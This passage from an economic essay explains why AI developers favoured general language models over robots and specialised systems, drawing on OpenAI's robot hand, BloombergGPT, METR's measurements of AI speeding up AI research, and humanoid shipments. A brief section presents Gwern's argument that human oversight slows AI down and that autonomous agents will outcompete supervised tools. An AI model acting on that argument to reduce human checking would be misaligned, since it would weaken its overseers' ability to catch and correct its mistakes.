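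AMI's plan is much like Moravec's, with industrial customers first and a universal machine later. But investors have already funded AMI's early research, so the company can spend about a billion dollars before it depends on its customers.

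## OpenAI's robot hand and its move to language models

LeCun wants machines to match a cat before anyone calls them intelligent. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, also started with physical skill. In 2019 its robotics team announced a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube. A year later OpenAI closed the team and concentrated on language models. This decision is unusually useful evidence because OpenAI tried both kinds of work before choosing between them.

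### Training the hand in simulation

Turning an object over in one hand is more a monkey's skill than a rat's. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, tried to teach this skill to a five-fingered hand with 20 motorized joints. Existing software worked out which moves would solve the cube, and a neural network had to make the fingers carry them out. Each move was either a quarter turn of the top face or a flip that brought a different face to the top.

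The network learned by reinforcement learning, entirely in simulation. It earned 5 points for each completed move and lost 20 for dropping the cube, with smaller rewards for getting closer to the goal. But nobody could simulate a Rubik's Cube accurately, because a real one has 26 small pieces that rub together and give a little, and it jams if one face isn't quite straight when another starts to turn.

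The team's answer was to vary the simulation's physical properties, as Tao and colleagues later did for their running robot. Engineers had previously chosen the amount of variation by hand, but Akkaya and colleagues automated the choice:

1. Training starts in a single simulated world, with settings based on measurements of the real hand.
2. From time to time, the program picks one property, such as the size of the cube, sets it to the edge of its current range and tests the network there.
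3. If the network does well, the program widens the range. If it does badly, the program narrows it.
4. Meanwhile, the network practises in worlds whose properties the program draws at random from the current ranges.

For the upper end of a range, $\phi$, the rule is

$$\phi \leftarrow \begin{cases} \phi + \Delta & \text{if } \bar{p} \ge t_H \\ \phi - \Delta & \text{if } \bar{p} \le t_L \end{cases}$$

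where $\bar{p}$ is the network's average performance at that edge, $t_H$ and $t_L$ are the marks for doing well and badly, and $\Delta$ is a small fixed step. By the end of training, the simulated cube could be anywhere from 4.9 to 6.6 cm wide and weigh from 36 to 158 grams, and gravity varied from about 60% to 140% of its real strength.

No single way of moving works in all of those worlds, so the network needed a memory that let it adjust. In simulation, its first flip took about 5.6 seconds and later ones about 4 seconds. When the researchers wiped its memory partway through, it slowed down again. They could also tell from the memory's contents, with more than 80% accuracy, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, even though nobody had trained the network to record this.

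Training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience and ran for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 other computers. Gathering that much experience with a thousand real hands would have taken 13 years of continuous operation. The real hand also broke, and the team had to redesign parts of it to make its tendons last longer.

### How often it solved the cube

The researchers tested each version of the network ten times on the real hand. To save labour, they gave the hand a solved cube and had it make a fixed sequence of scrambling moves, which is as hard as making the same moves in reverse. The full sequence had 43 moves, made up of 26 quarter turns and 17 flips. Half of it was 22 moves, 15 of them quarter turns. A trial ended if the hand dropped the cube, got stuck or completed 50 moves.

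| Network | Average moves completed | Completed half | Completed all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks' training, variation chosen by hand | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Two weeks' training, automatic variation | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Months of training, automatic variation | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Same network, relying on cameras alone | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The 20% is two successes out of ten, on a scramble about as hard as a Rubik's Cube can be. Nearly all scrambles need fewer turns to solve. But the best results relied on a special cube with sensors inside that measured how far each face had turned. With only cameras, the hand never finished the full sequence.

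These low scores conceal quite good performance on each move. If every move is equally likely to succeed, a 20% chance of completing 43 in a row means that each succeeds with probability

$$0.2^{1/43} \approx 0.963,$$

or about one failure in 27 moves. To complete the sequence 95% of the time, the hand could fail only once in about 840 moves, so it would have to be some 30 times more reliable.

The hand could still make several moves when the researchers put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together or poked it with a plush giraffe. Ordinary changes to the equipment may have caused more trouble. An older network had once turned a block to an average of 18.8 target positions in a row, but it averaged 4.0 when the team retested it. The researchers presumed that the drop was caused by changes they had made to the hand and the simulation between the two tests.

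### Why OpenAI closed the team

OpenAI closed its robotics team in October 2020 without announcing it. Co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who had worked on robotics for most of his time there, revealed the closure on a podcast the following summer. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, he said that "we can make a gigantic progress whenever we have access to data". He said many other fields were very rich in data, and the lack of it was holding robotics back.

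In *OpenAI abandons robotics research*, Oitzman (2021) quotes Zaremba as still believing "quite strongly" in the team's approach. But Zaremba thought it was missing some components for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which was OpenAI's goal. The team had started out hoping that robots could go very far by generating their own data. The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* gives a second reason for closing the team: OpenAI thought it could reach AGI faster without robots.

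The team was short of data even after using 13,000 years of simulated practice, because all of that practice was with one toy. To teach the hand to peel a potato, someone would have had to build a simulated potato with a skin that comes off, then probably train the hand for months again. Simulation could supply unlimited practice at a task that engineers had already described, but not the variety of tasks that a general-purpose system needs.

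### Text existed already, and movement didn't

Language models had that variety from the start. A few months before the closure, OpenAI had released GPT-3, which had learned from hundreds of billions of words, mostly from the web. People had already written them, on subjects from tax law to potato peeling, so OpenAI didn't have to pay anyone to produce them. Programmers had also put huge amounts of code online.

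Nobody had a similar reason to record movement in a form that a robot could use. Videos show what hands do, but not how hard they press or what signal a motor would need to do the same. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's pivot from robotics acknowledges the power of simulation* (2021) describes the usual substitute, in which people use controllers to operate a robot while it records the movements. Each hour of data collected this way takes at least an hour of someone's time. If 100 people each produced 1,500 usable hours a year, they would need almost seven years to match the million hours of video behind V-JEPA 2.

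Trial and error is also easier on a computer. A program can run a piece of code thousands of times and check each result automatically, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits reinforcement learning of this kind with much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. When a robot drops a cube, someone has to pick it up. Akkaya and colleagues ran only ten trials per network because trials on the real hand were expensive.

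Language models are also easier to sell. To serve another customer, OpenAI has to pay for more computing, but it doesn't have to build, ship and repair a machine. A model answers equally well on any suitable chip, whereas a skill learned for one robot hand may get worse when the hand's parts change. Customers can also put up with more mistakes from software, because they can delete a bad paragraph but can't undo the damage when a robot breaks a vase. A company can therefore sell a language model at a level of reliability that Moravec's factory buyers would have rejected in a robot.

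All this explains well why language came first, but not why a company would want a general-purpose system when iRobot had already built a good business on robots that did one chore.

### The wage bill

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A machine that matched a rat at everything a rat does would fall far short of that definition. The market for systems that met it would be enormous, because employers already pay for this work, mostly in wages, which are the largest regular expense of many businesses.

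A toy calculation, using round numbers close to recent American figures, shows how much difference this makes. It compares a robot that does one chore, which takes up a fifth of hotel and household cleaners' working time, with software that does 3% of clerical office work.

| | Cleaning robot | Office software |
|---|---|---|
| People in the occupation | 850,000 | 18 million |
| Average yearly pay | $36,000 | $50,000 |
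| Total yearly pay | $31 billion | $900 billion |
| Share of the work the system does | 20% | 3% |
| Pay for that share | $6 billion | $27 billion |

The software does a much smaller share of each person's job than the robot does, but the work it does accounts for more than four times as much pay. Even if a robot did everything cleaners do, including stairs and bathtubs, that work would account for only as much pay as about 3.4% of clerical work. The office figure also leaves out managers, accountants, programmers and lawyers, who together earn several times as much as clerical staff.

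Neither company would collect all the wages saved, because customers won't switch unless they save money, and competitors push prices down. If customers paid a fifth of the wages saved, the software would bring in about $5.4 billion a year and the robot $1.2 billion, from which its maker would also have to pay for the robots. Automating 3% of a job also doesn't necessarily let an employer cut 3% of the staff, since the time saved may come in five-minute pieces.

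OpenAI's researchers put a high value on this kind of help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's median researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at the prices it charges customers. Over 250 working days, that would be $600,000 a year. When researchers were asked what they would trade to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. That figure is probably too high for most workplaces, because these researchers work for the company that sells the product and were answering a hypothetical question about colleagues they wouldn't really have to dismiss.

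The wage argument favours systems that can do many kinds of work, but it doesn't favour desk work in particular. Americans who drive, build, cook, clean and carry things for a living together earn well over a trillion dollars a year, and a robot that could do most of those jobs would be at least as good a business as a chatbot. Wages also leave out some demand, since most people who bought a Roomba weren't paying a cleaner and wanted to save themselves the trouble. The size of the wage bill may therefore explain why investors prefer general-purpose systems to ones that do a single chore, but the supply of data better explains why the first general-purpose systems wrote text.

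### The Turing Trap

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, thinks companies have too much incentive to pursue those wages. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he separates automation, in which a machine takes over work that people do, from augmentation, in which it helps people do things they couldn't do before. He imagines that an inventor in ancient Greece had built robots that could do every job of the time. Nobody would have needed to herd sheep or make pots, but the Greeks still wouldn't have had vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the rise in living standards since then has come from new things like these rather than from cheaper versions of old ones.

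Brynjolfsson argues that several groups lean towards automation. Engineers like to copy people because human performance is a clear target, as it was in Turing's test. Managers find it easier to swap a machine into an existing process than to invent a new one. American tax law encourages automation by taxing income from work more heavily than income from capital, so an employer who replaces a worker with a machine may gain even if the machine is no more productive. The effects are political as well as economic, because people whose work a machine can do lose their bargaining power, and with it their ability to insist on a different policy.

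Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, replied in 2023 that the distinction is much less useful than it looks, because automating one person's task can augment someone else. London taxi drivers used to spend years memorising the city's streets. Navigation software automated that skill. This hurt those drivers but let many people without the training earn money by driving. On this view, an engineer who sets out to copy a human skill may end up reducing inequality, depending on whose skill it is.

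The reply is stronger against the claim that copying people necessarily harms workers than against the point about taxes, which would distort employers' choices even if automation helped most people. It also works best for scarce, well-paid skills. If AI gives a nurse some of a doctor's diagnostic ability, many more people can offer that service. Automating clerical work doesn't open up a restricted profession in the same way, because clerical workers were never a small, highly paid group.

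Brynjolfsson's argument also applies to animal abilities, though he didn't extend it to them. An explosives dog clearly augments human inspectors, because it can smell things they can't. For the same reason, an electronic nose that worked as well wouldn't replace any paid human work. If the incentives favour automation as much as he believes, companies will tend to neglect such machines, even where the machines would be worth more than another tool for writing emails.

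### AI that speeds up AI research

Language models are also commercially attractive because a better coding model helps its maker's engineers design the next one, unlike a better robot vacuum. The evidence that this feedback matters is recent.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures progress by a model's "time horizon". In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it explains that it first finds out how long a skilled person takes over each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software. It then fits a curve to the model's results, which has roughly the form

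$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. The time horizon is $h$, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time.

In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. In METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold each year.

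The 27-hour horizon compares models with people new to a project, on tasks that, unlike most jobs, have clear instructions and a definite right answer. It therefore doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for three days. The same update included tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on them. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America.

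Success rates inside AI companies are lower too. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded at 79% of jobs involving monitoring a training run but only 25% of those involving writing code to serve models to users. Naam argues from such figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's trend greatly overstates what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening.

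Naam is right about the level of performance, and the warning applies to anyone who reads 27 hours as a measure of ordinary work. But OpenAI's numbers also show rapid improvement. In March its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they completed a larger share of tasks twice as long, so the length of tasks they could handle at that success rate had more than doubled in seven months. Naam points out that growth looks much slower at an 80% success rate, which is closer to what an employer would want.

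Faster coding doesn't necessarily mean faster progress in AI, because researchers may spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run. METR tried to measure AI's overall effect on progress at Anthropic, where it had access to internal data from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main estimate, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. By those figures, the models would have improved only about 1.2 times as fast as before if Anthropic hadn't used AI.

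METR considers both numbers very uncertain and thinks the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. Staff had estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence.

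Even a doubling gives a company a strong commercial reason to work on models that write code before models that fold laundry, since coding models can help build the laundry-folding ones. They could write or improve plenty of robotics software, but they can't do as much about broken tendons or the hours it takes to record people moving things.

### What OpenAI said about its motives

OpenAI's public statements support the data explanation much better than the wage explanation. Zaremba said the obstacle was a lack of data, and he had no obvious reason to make this up. OpenAI did not mention wages in anything it published about the closure.

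OpenAI's charter described the company's goal in terms of paid work two years before OpenAI closed its robotics team, but this definition of AGI doesn't explain why OpenAI wanted to build it. The charter also says that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and that it expects to need substantial resources. In 2019, Brockman and Sutskever repeated the definition in *The OpenAI Mission* when they announced a new legal structure that would let the company raise more capital. It is reasonable to infer that a goal covering most paid work helped to attract that capital, but the documents don't support the inference that OpenAI chose the goal for that purpose.

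OpenAI has since become less attached to defining AGI by its economic value. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, keeps the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone but doesn't use that definition, and heise online (2026), in *OpenAI redefines its mission*, sees a shift of emphasis away from AGI. Companies write such statements for the public, so neither the earlier definition nor the newer text is strong evidence of what OpenAI's managers privately want.

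It is even harder to argue that OpenAI made the decision because AI could help with AI research. In 2020 language models could write very little useful code. Someone at OpenAI may have foreseen how they would develop, but Zaremba didn't give this as a reason. OpenAI now closely measures how much AI helps with AI research, but warns readers not to take its reports as a plan to let AI take over the development of its own successors.

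### Back to robots

OpenAI began rebuilding its robotics team in January 2025, according to The Decoder, and is now paying for the data it used to lack. Dir.bg's *OpenAI тихо влезе в роботиката* describes a laboratory in San Francisco where about a hundred people work mainly on collecting and processing recordings of movement. Operators work in three shifts, using hand controllers to make robot arms fold clothes or put slices of bread into a toaster. The company judges its staff by how many hours of good recordings they produce.

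This fits Zaremba's account of the closure. OpenAI would have had little reason to start again by collecting data on such a scale if it had simply thought robots unprofitable. It has also moved in the opposite order to the one Moravec expected, building a business on language models first and now hiring people to teach robots tasks such as making toast.

Engadget's *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* reports that the new team's short-term goal is a general-purpose robot that helps skilled workers build infrastructure, and its long-term goal is a personal robot for a much wider range of tasks. The team isn't aiming for the competence of an animal. OpenAI will build a humanoid, as several companies that have already invested heavily in them are doing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, expects "a cool demo in 2027" but doesn't think robots will be walking the streets until a few years after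 that.

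## BloombergGPT and the competition between specialised and general models

The case of BloombergGPT, a language model from the financial data company Bloomberg, concerns breadth rather than animal-level competence. It illustrates why a general-purpose system can displace a specialised one at the tasks the specialised one was built for. BloombergGPT had a general-purpose rival within months. The Roomba never did, and lost its customers to other vacuum cleaners.

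### Half finance, half everything else

A headline saying a company will cut 10,000 jobs sounds like bad news, but investors may welcome it. Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) used this example in *BloombergGPT* to explain why finance might need its own language model. They accepted that a general model would suit Bloomberg's wide range of tasks, but most of those tasks were financial, and they thought earlier specialised models had shown that "general models cannot replace them".

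They therefore mixed the two kinds of text. They collected roughly 709 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 51% from financial documents and the rest from general sources such as Wikipedia, books and computer code. Bloomberg's analysts had been gathering financial documents for forty years, but most of the financial text came from web pages, and Bloomberg's own journalism made up only 0.7% of the total.

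The model has 50.6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training ran on 512 data-centre chips for about 53 days, or

$$512 \times 53 \times 24 \approx 650{,}000 \text{ chip-hours},$$

and took $2.36 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. *FinGPT* (2023) puts the cost at $2.67 million, which doesn't include salaries or the forty years of collecting.

Specialising also limited how much text the team could use. The rules of thumb they followed suggested about 1.1 trillion tokens for their computing budget. They had run out of financial text and didn't want finance to fall below half of the total, so they didn't add more general text.

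Wu and colleagues compared BloombergGPT with three general models of 20, 66 and 176 billion parameters. The scores are averages out of 100.

| Tests | BloombergGPT | Best general model |
|---|---|---|
| Five public financial tasks | 62.5 | 54.4 |
| Five in-house tests of whether a text is positive or negative | 62.5 | 35.8 |
| Finding names in seven in-house collections | 62.6 | 64.8 |
| Finding companies in them and giving their stock symbols | 64.8 | 58.8 |

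BloombergGPT's largest lead, on the in-house tests of tone, probably exaggerates the value of financial knowledge. On one of these tests, a general model scored 14 when choosing between positive, negative and neutral. Random guessing would have scored about 33 or more, so the model was probably not performing the task as intended.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4 on the same tasks

Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, tested OpenAI's two general models on eight sets of financial tasks. Five were the public tasks Bloomberg had used. Outsiders had no access to BloombergGPT, so Li and colleagues took its scores from Bloomberg's paper. They also compared the two models with the best small models other researchers had trained for each task.

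The table gives each model's best score out of 100. For the two kinds of question about company reports, the score is the percentage of correct answers. The other scores combine the share of a model's answers that were right with the share of the right answers it found.

| Task | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | BloombergGPT | Small model for that task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of financial news | 86 | 79 | 51 | 84 |
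| Tone towards a particular subject | 88 | 78 | 75 | 87 |
| Tone of tweets about a stock | 72 | 70 | – | 72 |
| Classifying headlines about commodities | 86 | 75 | 82 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 57 | 52 | 61 | 83 |
| Working out how two named things are related | 47 | 30 | – | 56 |
| Single questions about company reports | 78 | 64 | – | 69 |
| Series of linked questions about company reports | 76 | 60 | 43 | 61 |

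GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks on which both were tested, and BloombergGPT did better only at finding names. The biggest difference in reasoning was on the linked questions, which require arithmetic with figures from a table. GPT-4 got 76% right and BloombergGPT 43%, while human experts got 89%. Skill with numbers helped more on these questions than extra training on financial text.

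The small models did much better against GPT-4 than BloombergGPT did. They were well ahead of GPT-4 at classifying headlines, finding names and working out relations. However, their skill could be very narrow. The program that scored 83 at finding names had trained on similar financial agreements, and the same kind of program scored only 17 after training on general text. BloombergGPT cost far more than a program for one task and was less capable than the best general model.

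For a given budget, training on financial text probably helped. BloombergGPT did better on most financial tasks than general models of roughly its own size, and Li and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's models may have done better than BloombergGPT because they were larger. But a company that sells to every industry can afford a much bigger budget than one that sells to a single industry.

A company can also fine-tune a general model, which means training it further on financial material. This is far cheaper, but the fine-tuned model still has the limits of the original. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested models on finding errors in financial documents. Two models fine-tuned for finance did substantially worse than two recent general models from the Qwen family, which scored only 40% and 43%.

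General models have since learned a great deal about finance. *JFinBench* (2026) uses questions from six Japanese finance certification exams held that year, in which local tax rules and accounting standards matter. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored over 93%. Passing an exam is easier than doing the job, but with general models scoring this high, a specialised model whose main advantage is knowing the subject would add little.

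### How many markets a general model needs

The size of the wage bill is one reason to want a system that can do many kinds of work. Fixed costs are another. Suppose that a specialised model costs $S$ to build for each market, such as finance or law. A general model costs $G$ to build, plus a smaller amount $a$ to adapt it to each market. Serving $n$ markets then costs $nS$ with specialised models and $G + na$ with the general one, so the general model is cheaper when

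$$n > \frac{G}{S - a}.$$

BloombergGPT's $2.67 million can stand for $S$. The other two figures here are assumptions, $100 million for the general model and $100,000 for each adaptation. In millions of dollars,

$$\frac{100}{2.67 - 0.10} \approx 38.9,$$

so the general model wins from the 39th market onwards. If it cost $1 billion, it would need 390 markets. On the other hand, $2.67 million is low for a specialised model because it covers only computing. If the true cost were $10 million, a $100 million general model would need only 11.

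The seller of a general model also doesn't have to identify all these markets in advance, because customers can try the model on their own work and discover uses the seller never thought of. iRobot, by contrast, had to build a new machine for each job.

The formula leaves out the cost of running the models, which can reverse the result. Suppose each market needs $q$ answers over the life of the model, and the general model costs $d$ more per answer. The condition becomes

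$$n > \frac{G}{S - a - qd}.$$

*From Small to Large* (2026), which compares language models on medical questions, gives an idea of how large $d$ might be. A thousand correct answers cost $3.29 from GPT-5.6 Luna and $0.32 from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a difference of about 0.3 cents per answer. Both are general models, so this shows only how widely prices can vary. With that difference and the original costs, 400 million answers per market would raise the threshold from 39 markets to 73. At about 865 million answers per market, or about 1.2 million a day over two years, the denominator reaches zero and the general model cannot catch up however many markets it serves.

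A business with that much work has good reason to look for a cheaper model, but it also has to consider mistakes. GPT-5.6 Luna was about one percentage point more accurate than DeepSeek V4 Flash. For every thousand questions, the customer would pay roughly $3 more for ten more correct answers, or 30 cents each. An office worker on $50,000 a year earns that in less than a minute. If someone has to spend even a few minutes fixing each mistake, the more expensive model costs less overall.

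### Small models inside agents

Running costs matter most for AI agents, programs that do a job by calling a language model many times and using tools such as web search. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA argue that most of these calls are for narrow, repetitive tasks, such as sorting a request into a category or filling in a command in a fixed format. They think a model with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, which can run on an ordinary computer, can handle most of these tasks. By their figures, a model with 7 billion parameters costs between a tenth and a thirtieth as much to run as one with 70 to 175 billion.

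They propose replacing the large model gradually:

1. Record the calls an agent makes to the large model, and the answers it gets.
2. Remove private information and group similar calls together.
3. Fine-tune a small model on each group. They suggest that 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough.
4. Send those calls to the small models, and retrain them as new examples come in.

The team estimated that small models could handle 40%, 60% and 70% of the calls in three existing agents. It based these figures on its judgement of what each agent does, and didn't test them by swapping in small models.

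*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from a home-automation system already in use. It compares seven models running on a local computer with two pay-per-use models from Anthropic. The table compares the best all-round local model, Gemma4 26B, with the stronger Anthropic model.

| What the model has to do | Gemma4 26B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
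|---|---|---|
| Decide what kind of request it is | 92% | 94% |
| Choose the type of action | 96% | 93% |
| Choose the exact devices and commands | 95% | 99% |
| Plan an automation with several steps | 88% | 84% |
| Write the code for it | 80% | 100% |

Only the difference in writing code was clearly larger than chance would explain. The difference in choosing devices came close, and a larger test might have confirmed it. Choosing devices needed the best model less than writing code did, but it accounted for 81% of the spending on Anthropic's models because each call had to list every device in the building.

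The team then tried 46 requests on the live system. With Claude Sonnet 5 doing everything, 40 succeeded for $2.47. With Claude doing only the planning and coding, 39 succeeded for $0.70. With local models doing everything, 36 succeeded with no bill.

These savings exclude the price of the local computer. The mixed arrangement saved $1.77 over 46 requests, or about 3.8 cents each. If the computer cost $4,000, it would take about 104,000 requests to pay for itself, even with free electricity. A household that made 50 requests a day would need almost six years.

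The NVIDIA researchers acknowledge that businesses face a similar problem, because it is harder to keep a specialised model in constant use. A chip costs about the same to rent whether or not it is being used. Suppose a small model costs a tenth as much per answer as a general model when both models' chips are fully busy. If the small model's chip is busy only 5% of the time and the general model's chips are busy 50% of the time, the two cost the same per answer.

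Small models can also fail in ways that an average score doesn't show. When asked to operate devices the building didn't have, one model that Kasnesis and colleagues tested operated something else 87% of the time. In a house, a model like this could turn on the heating when someone asks for a lamp that isn't there. Another model refused every request to operate a device, even valid ones.

All the local models in that study were small general models that had not been fine-tuned for home automation. The results therefore support using smaller models more than using specialised ones. Miessler (2026), in *Why I Believe in SOTA Models Over Custom Ones*, expects general models to get cheaper. He argues that wide knowledge helps even with narrow jobs, such as labelling emails, just as experience helps a person do them better. This is an opinion rather than a measurement, but it fits how small models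 have developed so far.

Other studies did test fine-tuning, with closer results. *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters to detect anxiety in social media posts. It scored 0.812, above GPT-5.6 Luna (0.806) but below Claude Sonnet 5 (0.846). *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) found that fine-tuned models with under a billion parameters could rival the leading general models at identifying how things in a text are related. Small fine-tuned models had beaten GPT-4 at the same kind of task in 2023. The general models in both 2026 studies had no training for the task, which gave the fine-tuned models an advantage, but a customer with plenty of labelled examples can use that advantage too.

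### Forecasting hurricanes

Weather forecasting is a much clearer success for specialised AI. Google DeepMind trained a model on decades of weather data and records of past storms to predict where hurricanes will go and how strong they will be. It can produce a forecast within minutes, while conventional models, which solve equations for the movement of the atmosphere, need hours on a supercomputer. Its forecasts of storms' paths were among the most accurate of the 2025 Atlantic season. Earlier AI weather models also predicted paths well, but tended to underestimate how strong a storm would become.

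A language model can't easily take over weather forecasting, because forecasts depend on measurements of wind, temperature and pressure. Reading everything written about hurricanes wouldn't tell anyone where the next one will be on Friday. A language model could still get a forecast from the weather model and explain it to the public, which would add to the demand for the specialised model.

BloombergGPT had no such protection, because it worked with text, which general models also handle, and a rival could find much of its material on the web. Specialised data protects a model better when general models can't learn the same thing elsewhere. But even then, it doesn't guarantee a profitable business. Governments give hurricane forecasts away, so we can't infer from the hurricane model's accuracy how much anyone would pay for it.

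### Many services or one agent

Before language models became popular, the engineer Eric Drexler predicted that specialised systems would remain the normal way to build AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that people value AI for what it does, such as translating a document or driving a car, and that no single service needs every ability. Developers could train separate components for vision, speech and planning, then combine them as each product required. One of the services would be developing new services. Together, the services could eventually do anything a single general agent could, so Drexler saw "no compelling value" in building one.

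Drexler thought this would also be safer. Developers can test a component separately, reuse it once it works, and have independent systems check one another's output. A self-improving agent that contains all the abilities would be harder to inspect.

He mentioned the criticism that so many different systems might cost too much to develop. He answered that AI researchers already worked this way, building narrow systems and combining them. That was a fair description in 2019, but it might not last, because once a single network can translate, write code and interpret pictures, its owner can spread the fixed cost of training across all three.

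Drexler's picture still fits many AI products. A company may use one general model as both a translator and a coding assistant, with different instructions and limits for each. Drexler had allowed for something like this when he wrote that a system can have a limited task without having limited knowledge. A translator, for example, benefits from knowing about the world. He was less accurate in expecting developers to achieve broad abilities mainly by combining narrow components.

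Gwern argues nearly the opposite in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Tool AIs give people information or advice, while agent AIs act on their own conclusions. Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools because customers want results. For example, someone who asks for directions wants to arrive, and would often rather not drive.

Speed is part of the argument. If a person's checking takes up a fraction $h$ of the total time, and AI makes everything else $s$ times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

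$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}.$$

The overall speedup can never exceed $1/h$, however large $s$ gets. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed. As the AI improves, the person becomes a bigger obstacle and may start to introduce more mistakes than they catch. Gwern says this happened in chess contests where each team combined people and computers, with human errors increasingly deciding the games from around 2007.

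Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from, run experiments and spend more computation on hard problems. An agent can always choose only to answer, so in principle it should never be worse than a tool. This assumes that it has learned when not to act. The home-automation model that operated the wrong devices clearly hadn't learned this, and a version that only made suggestions would have caused less trouble.

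Even if Gwern is right, AI could turn out to be either specialised or general. A Roomba is an agent, since it acts without asking anyone, but it does only one job, while a chatbot that only answers questions is a very general tool. Drexler's services could include agents, as long as each had a limited task. Gwern's argument about speed favours breadth mainly when a job crosses several specialities, because every handover takes time and can go wrong. Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents.

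### The cost of testing

Companies might also avoid general systems because they are hard to test. A forum post, *Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems*, points out that developers normally run a set of tests before they release a new version of their software. These tests are much harder to write for a program that is supposed to do anything, including tasks nobody has thought of yet, than for one that does a few things.

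A rough calculation shows how quickly the work grows. If a system fails at a task with probability $p$, the chance that it gets through $N$ independent trials without failing is $(1-p)^N$. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand attempts, a tester needs

$$0.999^N \le 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad N \approx 3{,}000$$

trials in a row without a failure. For 200 different tasks, that comes to 600,000 trials, and the company would have to repeat them whenever it changed the model. Someone also has to judge whether each answer is right.

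This is a serious obstacle where a single failure could kill someone, and a specialised system has an advantage there. But companies still sell general models, partly because many customers don't need such low failure rates and can test the model on their own work. Kasnesis and colleagues needed only 280 test cases to find out which calls in their system could use a cheaper model, and they didn't have to test that model on unrelated tasks.

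The same post suggests why companies might take on the extra work. The best product in a software market often earns most of the profit, and the post gives the hypothetical example of the best search engine earning a hundred times as much as the second best. If that also holds for general models, a small lead in quality could bring in enough profit to pay for a lot of testing.

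## Humanoid robots and single-purpose robots

A language model can switch from translating to coding when its user types a different request. The makers of humanoid robots want to offer the same flexibility for physical work. They hope to sell a single machine that can do almost any manual job a person does, instead of one machine for floors and another for lawns.

### Who buys humanoids

Companies shipped more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Xataka's *Imaginábamos a los robots humanoides trabajando en fábricas* (2026) reports that the year's total had passed 38,000 by the end of September. Nobody has an exact count, and estimates for the first half vary. Another research firm, Smart Analytics Global, found only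 19,100, while a Chinese industry group claims that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026).

Most of these robots don't do a factory worker's job. Counterpoint's count for the first half puts 34% in entertainment, 27% in research and the collection of training data, 19% in guiding or serving customers, about 13% in factories and 5% in warehouses. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives Smart Analytics Global's figure for industrial and commercial uses as over 70%. That seems to conflict with Counterpoint's count, but the two firms may only disagree about whether entertainment is a commercial use, since Counterpoint's shares for entertainment, service, factories and warehouses also add up to about 70%.

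The factory and warehouse robots are mostly still being tested. Counterpoint's Ethan Qi describes them as at the proof-of-concept stage in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). In one of the larger plans, the British company Humanoid expects to put 1,000 to 2,000 robots into the factories of Schaeffler, a German parts supplier, by 2032. The first should arrive between December 2026 and June 2027 and will handle boxes at first, according to Reuters' *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants* (2026).

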